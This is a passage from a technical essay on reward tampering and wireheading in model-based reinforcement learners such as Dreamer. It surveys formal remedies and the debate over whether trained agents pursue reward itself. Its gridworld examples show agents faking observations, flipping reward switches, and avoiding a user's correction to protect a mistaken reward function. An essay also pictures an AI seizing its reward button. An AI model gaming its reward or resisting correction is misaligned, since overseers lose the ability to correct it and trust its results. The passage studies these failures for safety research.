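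### Utility computed on a model of the world

Hibbard's reply changes what the agent maximises. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility on the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with caring about dogs that are out of sight. An owner who believes the dogs are resting in the kitchen judges their happiness by that belief, and would not judge them happier after watching a film of happy dogs.

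In the main example, the world has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, but with probability 0.01 it is reversed. The agent can see s and v, and it gets utility 1 whenever it names the current value of r, which it can't see. It also has a delusion box that can set both observations to any values.

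While the agent watches the world, it can name r every time, because r repeats the s it saw one step earlier. If it uses the box, it has to extrapolate from its last real observation and can't see any later reversals. Hibbard's rules imply that its best guess would be right only about 72 per cent of the time after 70 steps, and hardly more often than a coin toss after a few hundred. Fake observations don't help, because utility depends on r in the model and the agent knows that the box has no effect on r. The agent doesn't use the box because its model predicts lower utility if it does.

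Hibbard offers this as an example and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The incentive to keep watching comes from the randomness. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules could stop watching without losing anything. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the learned model has to contain something that matches that description. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) moves away from reward in a different way, by extending AIXI to any continuous utility function, but utility there is still a function of the history.

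Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a short formal version of Hibbard's argument. They let B stand for the agent's beliefs, so that B(s | a) is the probability of state s after action a, and B(r | s) is the probability of seeing reward r in that state. The two kinds of agent value an action as follows:

reward agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

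utility agent: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s)

Suppose an agent plays chess for a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and expects to win 70 per cent of its games, with no draws. To a reward agent, honest play is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per game, while rewiring the sensor so that it always reports a win is worth 1. To a utility agent whose utility function u is defined on the board, rewiring the sensor is worth only what happens on the board in the meantime.

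To prove this, Everitt and Hutter split the state into an inner state š, such as the position on the board, and a delusion d, which turns the reward the agent should receive into the one it observes. If u depends only on š, then summing over the possible delusions removes d from the formula, and the agent has no incentive to delude itself. If delusion can change u by at most a small amount ε, the incentive is correspondingly small.

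The condition on u is essential, because defining utility over states is not enough. Everitt and Hutter give the counterexample u(š, d) = d(u′(š)), where u′ is the reward the agent should get. This is a valid function of the state, but it is highest wherever d turns every reward into 1. A designer could try to avoid such functions, but if the states are the internal codes of a neural network, it may be very hard to tell which part of a code describes the board and which describes the sensor.

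Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that learns the utility function u from reward and predicts both the reward it will observe and the reward implied by its beliefs about u. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. Rewiring a sensor makes them disagree, because the agent is sure it will observe a reward of 1 but not sure that u would assign one. In a toy world of 20 states, an ordinary reward agent always chose a state where a delusion gave the maximum reward of 3, while under most settings the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states without delusion.

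### Judging the future by the present reward function

Another remedy leaves the agent with a reward function but fixes which version of it counts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* explains this with a small gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step the reward is

Rₜ = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

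The designers want diamonds, so the first parameter should be +1 and the second −1. But they start out reversed, so the program rewards rocks. One square holds the user, who corrects both parameters if the agent passes by. Two other squares are switches that flip the sign of a parameter when the agent steps on them.

A standard agent adds up the rewards it will observe, using whatever parameters are in force at each later step. A current-reward-function agent predicts the later states in the same way but scores them all with its current parameters. Suppose the current-reward-function agent could bring in two rocks and the diamond. If it flipped the diamond switch first, the environment would give a reward of 3 per step for this. Under its current parameters, the same result scores 2 − 1 = 1 and two rocks alone score 2, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the switch.

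That leaves the question of what the agent assumes about its own later choices, which will follow the parameters in force at the time. The behaviour of an optimal agent in each case is:

| Agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward-maximiser | Uses the parameters in force at each later step | Sets both parameters to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward-function agent that allows for changes | Uses the present parameters, and expects its later choices to follow the later ones | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
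| Current-reward-function agent that ignores changes | Uses the present parameters, and plans as if they would guide all its later choices | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner | Treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

An agent that takes into account possible changes to its reward function protects that function from correction, even when the function is mistaken. If the agent ignores such changes, it can be corrected, but it does not protect a good reward function from accidental changes.

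These results require that the reward function does not directly affect the state and that rewards depend only on the state. If the first condition fails, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it intends to cooperate. For the agent that allows for changes, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might modify it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

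### False inputs to an honest reward function

An agent can leave its reward function unchanged and still gain reward by feeding it false observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, and it gets the highest reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Judging the future by the present reward function doesn't prevent this, because the present function also gives the fake diamonds a high score.

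If the agent acts on the same observations that determine its reward, it has a reason to avoid the pictures, since they hide things it may need to see. It no longer has that reason if the reward function has its own camera.

The proposed solution, which comes from Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's belief state instead of its latest observation. A belief state is a summary of the history that the agent uses to predict what it will see next. In the gridworld, trying to add a fifth picture clears the lens, and the real diamonds come back into view. Keeping track of where the real diamonds are, even while the pictures hide them, therefore helps a model predict future observations. A reward function based on this part of the belief state would give no reward for the pictures.

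But the reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly. If it misinterprets some belief states, the agent may be able to "game" it by entering those states. Retraining the predictive model can also change what a belief state means. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is present as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so an unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

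### From the ideal agent to a Dreamer actor

The algorithm for the belief-based agent that ignores changes looks a lot like imagination training. For each possible policy, the agent predicts the belief states that would follow from its current one, scores them with its current reward function and adds up the scores. It then follows the policy with the highest total. Dreamer uses latent states instead of belief states, a reward head instead of the reward function, and gradual training of the actor instead of a search over policies.

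*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* does not discuss Dreamer, and it leaves agents that gather data and learn in separate phases to later work, though it says many of its results should carry over. Applying the theory to a Dreamer actor is therefore an inference. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give some support for applying it to a network whose training is over. They call the utility of such a network "a kind of fiction", since the network no longer receives reward, but they expect it to act as if it were optimising the reward function from its training.

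The theory and Dreamer differ most in where the reward function comes from. The theory starts with a function that a designer wrote or a user corrected. Dreamer's reward head learns to predict the signal, which in Everitt and Hutter's notation is d(u′(š)), the proper reward after any delusion has altered it. In records without tampering, the signal and the proper reward are identical, so a head that tracks either one fits the data equally well. Once the records contain tampering, only a head that tracks the signal fits. The signal is also the utility function that Everitt and Hutter use to show how an agent can endorse its own delusion. Dreamer also lacks the second set of predictions that their restricted agent uses as a check.

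### Tampering the agent has never experienced

Suppose a Dreamer agent has trained in the rocks-and-diamonds world with the parameters set correctly and has never touched a switch. Its reward head has learned to predict +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. In an imagined rollout, the actor might flip the rock switch and push a rock into the goal area. The environment would then give a reward of +1, but the head has not been trained on that case and would presumably still predict −1, so the actor would learn to leave the switch alone.

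So the actor should behave like a current-reward-function agent that ignores changes, because imagined rollouts contain no retraining of the reward head. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser, by contrast, can infer from any kind of evidence that a box probably exists, and act once the probability passes its threshold. The Dreamer actor has nothing that corresponds to P. If ordinary play earns 0.8 per step, it would take a predicted reward well above 0.8 for the states that follow from using the box to draw the actor to it.

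The reward head could make such a prediction even if its training data contained no tampering. In a video game that displays the score, for example, the head might have learned to predict reward from the display. It would then predict high reward for any imagined state in which the displayed score was rising, even if the agent had altered the display. Training on ordinary play would not have revealed the problem, because the display always matched what happened in the game.

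Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested something close to this. In one experiment, they fitted a reward model to data without tampering or other reward hacking, froze it, and had agents learn from its predictions in environments where reward hacking was possible. In five of seven tasks, the agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the other two, they did worse because of errors in the reward model. In one run with a simulated legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. These agents learned from real experience with predicted rewards, so the experiment tests the reward model but not the imagined dynamics.

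### Tampering recorded as high reward

A single accident during exploration could end this protection. In Opryshko and colleagues' version of rocks and diamonds, for example, the actor might come across a switch that changes the reward for each rock from −1 to +10. Once the dataset contained enough of those +10 rewards, training would push a Dreamer actor towards the switch, just as it would towards the Super Mario bug.

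The current-reward-function argument doesn't rule this out, because retraining has changed the reward head, and the new head assigns high reward to the result of tampering. Everitt and Hutter make this point about model-based agents in general, arguing that they wirehead when they predict that the deluded state will give full reward.

Comparing predicted return with real return would not reveal the problem, because the reward head predicts +10 and the environment gives +10. Agents trained directly on real reward are equally vulnerable. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports an example with PPO, a standard algorithm that trains on real reward. The agents could top up a capped signal that represented their own satisfaction. In both tasks, they ended episodes with their needs relieved but the task unsolved, even though solving it was the optimal policy at every setting the experimenters checked.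 Limited learners can therefore wirehead even where an idealised agent would solve the task. A modest penalty for topping up the signal brought the agents back to the task.

The actor may learn something narrower from such a record than a desire for reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay about agents that can learn about reward only by experiencing it, points out that a reward model changes only when its predictions are wrong. If it already predicts the reward from eating candy, learning that a certain brain signal accompanies the candy creates no error, so the signal gains no value of its own. By the same reasoning, ordinary diamond rewards would not train Dreamer's reward head to assign value to the reward signal. The +10 would produce a large error, but the head could correct it by predicting high reward for rocks with this switch on. An actor trained on that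 head might well ignore a different switch.

Opryshko and colleagues' main method is designed to keep such records out of the training data. When the reward in a new experience differs from the reward model's prediction, the agent makes two trial copies of itself, trains one with the experience and one without, and scores both resulting policies with its current reward model and value estimates. It keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the score. This applies the current-reward-function idea to learning itself. In all seven tasks, agents using the method performed comparably, as measured by the true reward, to agents trained on that reward.

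The method first needs some training in which the hack is unavailable. In a box-moving task, 300 steps of this were enough for every run to avoid the hack, but without them the method did no better than ordinary training. It also fails if the reward model already rewards the hack. Opryshko and colleagues mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. A reward model that had learned to reward boosts would not prevent this.

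### False observations that corrupt the latent state

Now suppose that the agent can stick a picture of a diamond on its lens, while the environment still bases reward on real diamonds. The encoder maps the picture to a latent state that represents a diamond, and the reward head predicts +1, but the environment gives no reward. Unlike in the switch case, the bad outcome would show up in the real return.

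Training could reinforce this trick, and a more accurate world model would not prevent it. The world model learns to predict the latent state that the encoder will compute from the next image. If the encoder wrongly represents the picture as a diamond, an accurate world model will predict that wrong representation.

Real experience would counteract this, since every use of the picture adds a reward of zero to the dataset. The reward head can learn to predict zero for the picture only if the latent state distinguishes it from a real diamond. It might, because the latent state carries information from earlier steps and could record that the agent had just put a picture on its lens. Otherwise, the head has to predict the same reward for both. If the dataset contains equal numbers of real and fake diamonds, that prediction would settle at about 0.5, which is too high for the fakes and too low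 for the real ones.

*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark that tests four Dreamer-style agents against manipulated images, explains why a false observation can do so much damage in this design. The same encoder feeds the whole system, so a disturbance in the image can alter the current action, the latent state carried to later steps, the value estimates and the imagined trajectories. An attacker changes the images in this benchmark, which leaves open whether a Dreamer actor would learn to change its own.

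Hibbard's remedy of computing utility from the agent's model of the world helps only if the model represents the real world separately from the false observation. Opryshko and colleagues encountered this problem in a task where an agent waters tomatoes and can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Their method prevented the hack only when they gave it a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they really are. Dreamer has no such model, because it learns its world model from the same images that the bucket falsifies.

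Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the remedy requires an accurate model, and adds that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. An actor that pursues a picture of a diamond rather than a real one may be making the same kind of mistake.

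## The dispute over whether learned values aim at reward or at its causes

An idealised reward-maximiser seeks reward by definition, but a trained network's behaviour depends on weights that training has adjusted, and researchers disagree about what those weights make it pursue. They have argued about this since at least 2021, largely in essays and comment threads on the forum LessWrong, and mostly by reasoning about how learning works. Few of them had Dreamer in mind, and their arguments usually concern real reward, so the arguments need some adjustment before they apply to an actor that learns from predictions.

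### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent without becoming what the agent wants. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so the agent doesn't need to represent reward explicitly or search for it. This is close to the motivational sense of seeking predicted reward, except that the agent seeks the real reward signal rather than a prediction of it.

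Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At that moment, the robot's network is processing information about trash, cans and grippers, so training strengthens computations about those things. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", to avoid implying that it must feel good. If the robot later learns that the button triggers updates to its network, it has no obvious reason to seek them, because its training has not strengthened computations about updates.

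One objection is that the robot might think about reward early on, and that training might then strengthen those thoughts. Turner accepts that this can happen, and expects intelligent agents to end up caring about reward a little. But he sees no reason to single out reward in advance, since a robot working in a blue room might equally think about blue walls.

Another objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should select for agents that care about reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care mainly about it. If the goal in every training maze is also the only red object, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. This is a good reply, but by the same reasoning selection doesn't favour an agent that cares about trash over one that optimises for reward, so Turner's case depends on his guess that agents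 learn to care about things like trash first.

In November 2022 he withdrew the essay's statement that reward reinforces the preceding computations, because that isn't true of policy gradients in general. The essay now describes reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations, which makes it harder to infer what a robot will value from what it was "thinking about". In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE, which learn directly from experience without a world model.

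### Planners, and learners that contain planners

The writer Gwern objected that the argument leaves out the algorithms that matter most, those that plan. A planner uses a model to work out which actions would bring reward, including reward it has never received. If someone tells a planner that the cheese in a maze has moved, it goes to the new place, while an agent that runs on habit has to fail at the old place first.

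Gwern also doubts that the claim holds for model-free learners, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that contains a planner. The example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers, one of which pays better. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs, which learns to choose left because left pays better. If the experimenter then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing left. Even if training resumes, it unlearns its old preference only slowly.

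A recurrent network, which has a memory, adapts to a new swap even with its weights frozen, if it receives its past rewards as input and the same algorithm has trained it through many swaps. It chooses the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the correct one, because it has learned to weigh the evidence that a swap has happened.

To see where a number like five could come from, suppose the better lever gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the worse one 30 per cent, and the odds that they have just swapped start at 1 to 49. An unrewarded pull is 7/3 times as likely after a swap as without one, so each failure multiplies the odds by 7/3. Ignoring the chance of another swap in the meantime, four failures in a row bring the odds to about 30 to 49, and a fifth brings them to about 69 to 49. A swap is then more likely than not, so the network should switch levers after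 five failures.

The example shows that a policy-gradient algorithm can produce a network that tracks reward and adapts to it. It doesn't show that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because pulling levers has no purpose apart from the reward, so the network has no other outcome to give up for it.

A Dreamer actor would also struggle to learn this trick, because its latent state can record past rewards only if they leave a visible trace, such as a score on the screen.

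Turner accepts that an agent optimises reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for reward, as in AIXI. He does not accept that this describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero searches through possible moves, but usually stops before the end of the game and uses a network to estimate how good each position is. The network learned from wins and losses, so Turner argues that the whole system might aim at something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He adds that AlphaZero plays extremely well with its search switched off.

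Gwern replies that search corrects the network's mistakes. With enough search, the program reaches the actual ends of games, where the rules determine the result, and any tendency to overvalue capturing pieces stops affecting its play. Go and chess programs of this kind will sacrifice pieces or territory when they are ahead, because their reward depends on whether they win, not by how much. Gwern regards the network as a cache, which speeds up a calculation without changing its purpose.

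Turner and Gwern disagree partly about how much search to assume. Turner describes AlphaZero as it runs, while Gwern describes what it approaches as the search grows.

That limit is different for an agent with a learned model. AlphaZero has the rules of Go, so more search brings it closer to the best play in the real game. Dreamer has to learn both the rules and the scoring, so more search, or more practice in imagination, brings it closer to the best policy according to its model. This could correct a critic that overvalues a state the reward head scores correctly, but it would not correct the reward head. Gwern's argument, applied to Dreamer, therefore implies an actor that seeks predicted reward, at least in the behavioural sense.

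### Where an actor that does not search falls

Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, chose each action by searching through the predicted outcomes of many action sequences. Hafner explains that Dreamer avoids this computationally heavy search by "decoupling planning and acting", so that all the planning happens during training.

It is unclear whether Turner's 2023 note covers such an actor. DreamerV3 trains its actor with REINFORCE, which the note names, but it does so on rollouts from a model, so the setting isn't model-free. The body of *Reward is not the optimization target* is less restrictive. Turner had considered a few model-based designs and thought the key lessons would carry over, although the design would substantially affect which values an agent acquired.

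Turner has also commented on DreamerV3, though he had not read the paper closely. Someone asked him whether his findings about a maze-solving network would hold for an agent trained with DreamerV3. The original network reached a piece of cheese in about 69 per cent of test mazes. Turner expected the DreamerV3 agent to miss the cheese sometimes too, and said he would be very surprised by a success rate above 99 per cent. He added that the case would be substantially different if the agent planned with its world model at decision time. The questioner, who knew that DreamerV3 does no tree search when it acts, gave even odds of a success rate above 90 per cent and a one in five chance of a rate above 99 per cent. Both forecasts are only guesses, but Turner's shows that he considers an imagination-trained actor to be much like any other policy network.

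Elsewhere Turner has criticised designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. He argues that if training succeeds in making the actor want high scores, it will care about the evaluations and not about what they were meant to measure, such as diamonds. Dreamer's reward head and critic are graders in roughly this sense. The criticism is consistent with his essay because it applies only if the actor comes to want high scores, and an actor trained on grades may come to want something else.

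Gwern's argument also covers an actor like this. Planning takes a lot of computation, so it often makes sense to compress a planner into habits that take little. In the bandit, once the network has determined when to switch, it can be replaced by a short rule that adds up past rewards and changes levers when the total is too low. Dreamer's actor is a compression of this kind, and it learns whatever the imagined rollouts favoured.

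Even if Turner is right about what the actor wants, the actor could still exploit its model. The updates push it towards overrated states whether it has learned to value high predictions, cheese or the states themselves. His argument addresses the motivational sense of seeking predicted reward but gives little reassurance about the behavioural sense.

### Wanting the things that predict reward

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Steven Byrnes, 2021) starts from agents much closer to Dreamer. These agents learn a world model, learn to predict reward from it, and choose actions they predict will be rewarding. Unlike Dreamer's actor, they also plan with the model as they act.

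Byrnes describes such an agent as a planner with desires, plus a "little demon" that edits them. The demon compares the reward that arrived with how much the planner desired what just happened, and adjusts the desires to shrink the difference. It doesn't understand the world or know what the desires mean. The planner can only desire things its world model has a concept for, such as candy or friendship. It therefore wants candy rather than reward, even though the planner and demon together maximise reward. In Dreamer, the reward head and critic correspond to the desires, and the losses that train them correspond to the demon.

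A world model can also contain a concept of the agent's own reward, and the demon might attach desire to that. Byrnes distinguishes two possible results:

- An agent with a weak wireheading drive wants higher reward, other things being equal.
- An agent with a strong wireheading drive wants higher reward and cares about nothing else.

He thinks almost all people have something like the weak drive and hardly anyone has the strong one. We like to feel good, but we care about other things too. He expects the same of agents that learn in this way, because the demon's attention is divided between the reward signal and things like food, friends and stubbed toes.

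His reasons for doubting that reward itself would receive much of the credit apply only partly to Dreamer. One reason is that if credit goes mainly to things that slightly precede an unexpected reward, the reward signal comes too late. But Dreamer's reward head predicts each reward from the latent state of the same time step, so if that step's image shows the score going up, the head can use it.

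Byrnes also suggests that learners may favor crediting simple functions of what they sense over abstract knowledge. This would make a robot less likely to credit its reward circuitry, which it knows about only in the abstract. In a video game, though, a flashing score counter may be one of the simplest reward predictors in the image.

His remaining reason, which he calls "Finders Keepers", is the one behind his candy example, that a well-predicted reward leaves no error to give anything else credit. This depends on the order in which the agent learns. Suppose a reward head computes

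r̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 when the agent gets a diamond and x₂ is 1 when the score counter flashes. If the head has already learned w₁ = 1 before the counter appears, its error is zero and w₂ stays at zero. If the counter has been there from the start and both weights begin at zero, gradient descent raises them together until each is 0.5. The head would then predict half the usual reward for a flashing counter with no diamond. Many games show the score from the first frame, so Finders Keepers may not help much there.

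Byrnes later illustrated the general idea with cocaine, which he has never taken. He knows that it would produce intense feelings, but he is more or less indifferent to taking it, because reading about a drug barely changes what a person desires. Similarly, Dreamer's world model might predict an image of a rapidly rising score while its reward head predicted no unusual reward. The actor would train on the reward head's prediction.

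In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes puts more emphasis on the pressure toward seeking reward itself. The longer learning shapes an agent's desires, the better they match its reward function, including errors and edge cases such as wireheading. An agent could resist by avoiding experiences that would change what it wants, which Byrnes calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". He avoids cigarettes, for example, so that he won't come to want them. Turner similarly argues that an intelligent trash-collecting robot would refuse to press its own reward button, because it would foresee that pressing it would make it care less about trash.

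Dreamer's imagined rollouts can't teach such foresight, because they include no retraining. A Dreamer actor may stay away from the button because the reward head gives it a low score, but only for as long as that score stays low.

### The button, the video and the wire

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes explains how to make an agent want someone to press a reward button, a case where an agent would seem most likely to want reward itself. The agent first needs to understand the world well. It then needs to be rewarded by a few real presses, because a description would not be enough. It also needs to see each press, perhaps on a video feed, so that a noticeable event reliably comes just before the reward. Byrnes considers this a terrible plan for controlling a powerful AI, because the AI would try to seize the button.

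A reader asked how this fits with Turner's essay. Byrnes replied that Turner was denying that an agent must come to want the button pressed, while Byrnes himself was claiming that someone can make it want that. He thinks both claims are right. Wanting the button pressed, like wanting dinner, is also different from wanting reward.

In an exchange in the comments on his *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes imagined a big red button on a wall that sends a reward of +1 through a wire behind the wall when someone presses it. He argued that an agent might well seize the button but wouldn't necessarily break open the wall and short the wire, even if it understood wiring perfectly well.

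The other commenter found this "awfully delicate". A very simple agent would be happy with a video of the button, which looks the same as the real one. A smarter agent would care about the real button, but a slightly smarter one would notice that the wire matters more and follow it to its own reward circuit. On this view, people mostly refuse to wirehead because evolution gave them a concern for reality, and learning from reward within a lifetime would not have been enough.

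Byrnes answered that the video would soon lose its appeal if the agent kept learning, because no reward would follow it. He agreed that shorting the wire would be addictive once the agent had tried it. Until then, the agent would judge the idea by its existing desires, and if it loved the button, it would see the short circuit as destroying the thing it loved.

His two answers conflict in a simple reward head. Suppose the head uses the same formula as before, with x₁ for a button that looks pressed and x₂ for a live wire, which the agent can see on a meter. Both features were present from the start, so each has a weight of 0.5. The agent then watches videos of the button until the head has learned that the videos bring no reward.

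| Situation | Button looks pressed | Wire is live | Predicted reward before the videos | Predicted reward after the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the button | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent watches a video | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The agent shorts the wire | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The only weights that fit both the real presses and the videos are 0 for the button and 1 for the wire. Learning that the videos earn no reward therefore also teaches the reward head to predict full reward for a short circuit it has never seen. A Dreamer actor could then learn in imagination to short the wire, and doing so in the real environment would produce the predicted reward.

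This supports the sceptical commenter, but only if the reward head is rigid. A neural network could instead learn that reward requires both a pressed button and a live wire, and so predict no reward for the short circuit. If the agent had never seen a meter or the wire, the head could not have attributed any reward to the wire. Byrnes's agent, which knows all about wiring, falls between these cases. The recorded rewards fit either prediction equally well, so what its reward head would predict depends on how it generalises.

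### Exploration inside the model

Turner argues that agents won't explore their way into wireheading. The theorems that guarantee optimal behaviour assume that the algorithm covers every state and action. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the ones that lead to it. If drugs on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, their value would eventually reach the agent's present location, and the agent would set off to get them. But an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that practical agents won't explore that way, and that the theorems therefore can't be used to predict whether they will wirehead.

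Dreamer complicates this because its actor can practise things the agent has never done. Hafner shows that, given only five images, the world model can predict 45 frames ahead in sequences the agent had not encountered. The actor may therefore get a lot of imagined practice at a trick it would almost never discover in reality.

Suppose that tampering takes five particular actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, and that the agent can start the sequence from one in every 1,000 states it visits. Over the 50 million real steps of a DreamerV2 run, the agent would tamper 0.5 times on average. The same run includes 468 billion imagined states, or about 31 billion rollouts of 15 steps. If these rollouts start from the same mix of states, the actor would tamper about 300 times in imagination. With DreamerV1's pathwise update, the actor might not need to complete the sequence by chance,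 because the slope of the predicted reward could lead it there.

This practice teaches the actor to tamper only if the model predicts high reward for tampering. If the reward head gives the tampered state a low score, the 300 imagined attempts train the actor to avoid it and make a real attempt less likely. Turner's barrier can therefore be stronger for Dreamer than for a model-free agent, as long as the predicted reward stays low. If the head overrates the tampered state, the barrier disappears before the agent has done anything in the real world.

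Turner considers an agent that accidentally presses its reward button early in training, and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. This would be a poor safeguard for Dreamer, whose training doesn't teach that foresight. Once the reward head has learned from a real press, the critic passes the new value back through imagined states, much as value iteration does. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5 per cent of its full value, so the actor could learn to head for the button from many steps away.

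The likelihood of such accidents depends on how the agent explores. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Turner's essay, expected agents that combine a world model with creative exploration to be much more prone to exploratory leaps, perhaps including something like wireheading. Sourbut pointed out that people keep inventing new ways to wirehead, even though societies work hard to discourage them. Human hardware is also messy and hard to tamper with, and attempts usually damage our abilities, which may not be true of a machine.

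Sourbut admitted to having no real account of how creative exploration works. A standard Dreamer agent does little of it and explores mostly through randomness in its actor's choices. An agent with an added bonus for visiting states that its model predicts badly would be more likely to try an unfamiliar switch, even if its reward head predicted no reward from it, because the bonus rewards finding out what the switch does.

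## Proofs about when a learned model ranks policies wrongly

An actor that fully maximises predicted return can miss the best real return available to it only if the world model ranks a worse policy at least as high as a better one. Mathematicians can prove a fair amount about when this happens without knowing much about the networks. Their results concern the behavioural sense of seeking predicted reward. They can't show what an actor wants, because the proofs define a policy as just a set of action probabilities.

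### Choosing the best of several estimates

Suppose an investor has to choose one of three investments, all worth exactly zero. The estimate of each is right on average, but its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the investor expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this disappointment can occur even when the estimates are unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favours whichever option happens to be overestimated.

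The curse weakens as the options move further apart in true value. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives these figures for three options:

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

(The original paper had 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

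The overestimate grows with the number of options. With 100 equally good options, the highest estimate averages about 2.5, and with 1,000 it averages about 3.2. Training an actor amounts to searching a huge number of policies, but similar policies share most of their errors, so they don't count as separate draws.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If true values vary around zero about as much as the errors do, every estimate should be halved. This removes the disappointment on average, but the same option still ranks first. The adjustment changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1. A familiar option with an estimate of 1 and a typical error of 0.2 is adjusted to 0.96, while an unfamiliar one with an estimate of 1.5 and a typical error of 1 is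 adjusted to 0.75, so the familiar option now ranks first. Dreamer doesn't adjust its predicted rewards this way, even when they are based on little data.

### Noise that averages out and errors that do not

The optimiser's curse is consistent with the finding by Timor and colleagues that zero-mean noise in the rewards leaves the score-function gradient right on average. In the optimiser's curse, each investment keeps the same error, whereas the theorem assumes a new error for every reward.

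The score-function update multiplies each reward by ∇ ln π(a|s). If η is a fresh error that doesn't depend on the states and actions so far, the two factors average separately:

E[ η ∇ ln π(a|s) ] = E[η] × E[ ∇ ln π(a|s) ] = 0

because E[η] is zero. Timor and colleagues show that the variance this noise adds to the gradient estimate is at most

σ² H W² / ( K (1 − γ)² )

where σ² is the variance of the noise, H is the number of steps in a rollout, K is the number of rollouts, and W² is the average, over rollouts, of the largest squared length that ∇ ln π(a|s) reaches.

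Suppose an actor goes left or right with equal probability, and the real reward is 1 on the left and 0.8 on the right. The gradient should favour left by 0.2. If each reward on the right has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, a single visit is almost useless, but the average of 1,250 visits is typically off by about 0.03. If the reward head instead predicts 1.1 for the right every time, the gradient favours right by 0.1, however many visits the actor makes.

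A reward head repeats its mistakes, so they behave much more like the investor's errors than like fresh noise, even if they average to zero across all states. Some of the error may still cancel, because the world model samples its latent states at random and the head may err in different directions on neighbouring states. But this cancellation also requires an update proportional to the reward. Dreamer 4's update uses only the sign of the advantage, and noise can change how often the advantage is positive without changing its average.

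Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trace both kinds of error through a whole training run. Their agents are language models that write code for research tasks, and the world model is another language model that predicts how well the code would score, which saves running it. They write the predicted score as the real score plus a bias of at most B plus noise with a standard deviation of at most σ. After T updates, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable score is at most

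(a term that shrinks as T grows) + O(B²) + O(σ²)

where O(B²) means at most some constant times B². Smaller update steps reduce the noise term. Neither smaller steps nor more of them reduce the bias term. This is an upper limit, so a biased model may cost less than that, and the proof assumes that the slope of the real return always leads towards the best policy.

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues actually run the code in about 10 per cent of cases and fit a rising curve that converts predicted scores into real ones. The curve can correct a world model that scores everything too high. If the model ranks two solutions in the wrong order, though, the curve can at most give them equal scores. The policy update also uses the real scores directly, and gives them more weight when the curve fits badly.

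### How far predicted and real return can differ

Timor and colleagues also limit the gap between real and predicted return, with one term for the reward head and one for the dynamics:
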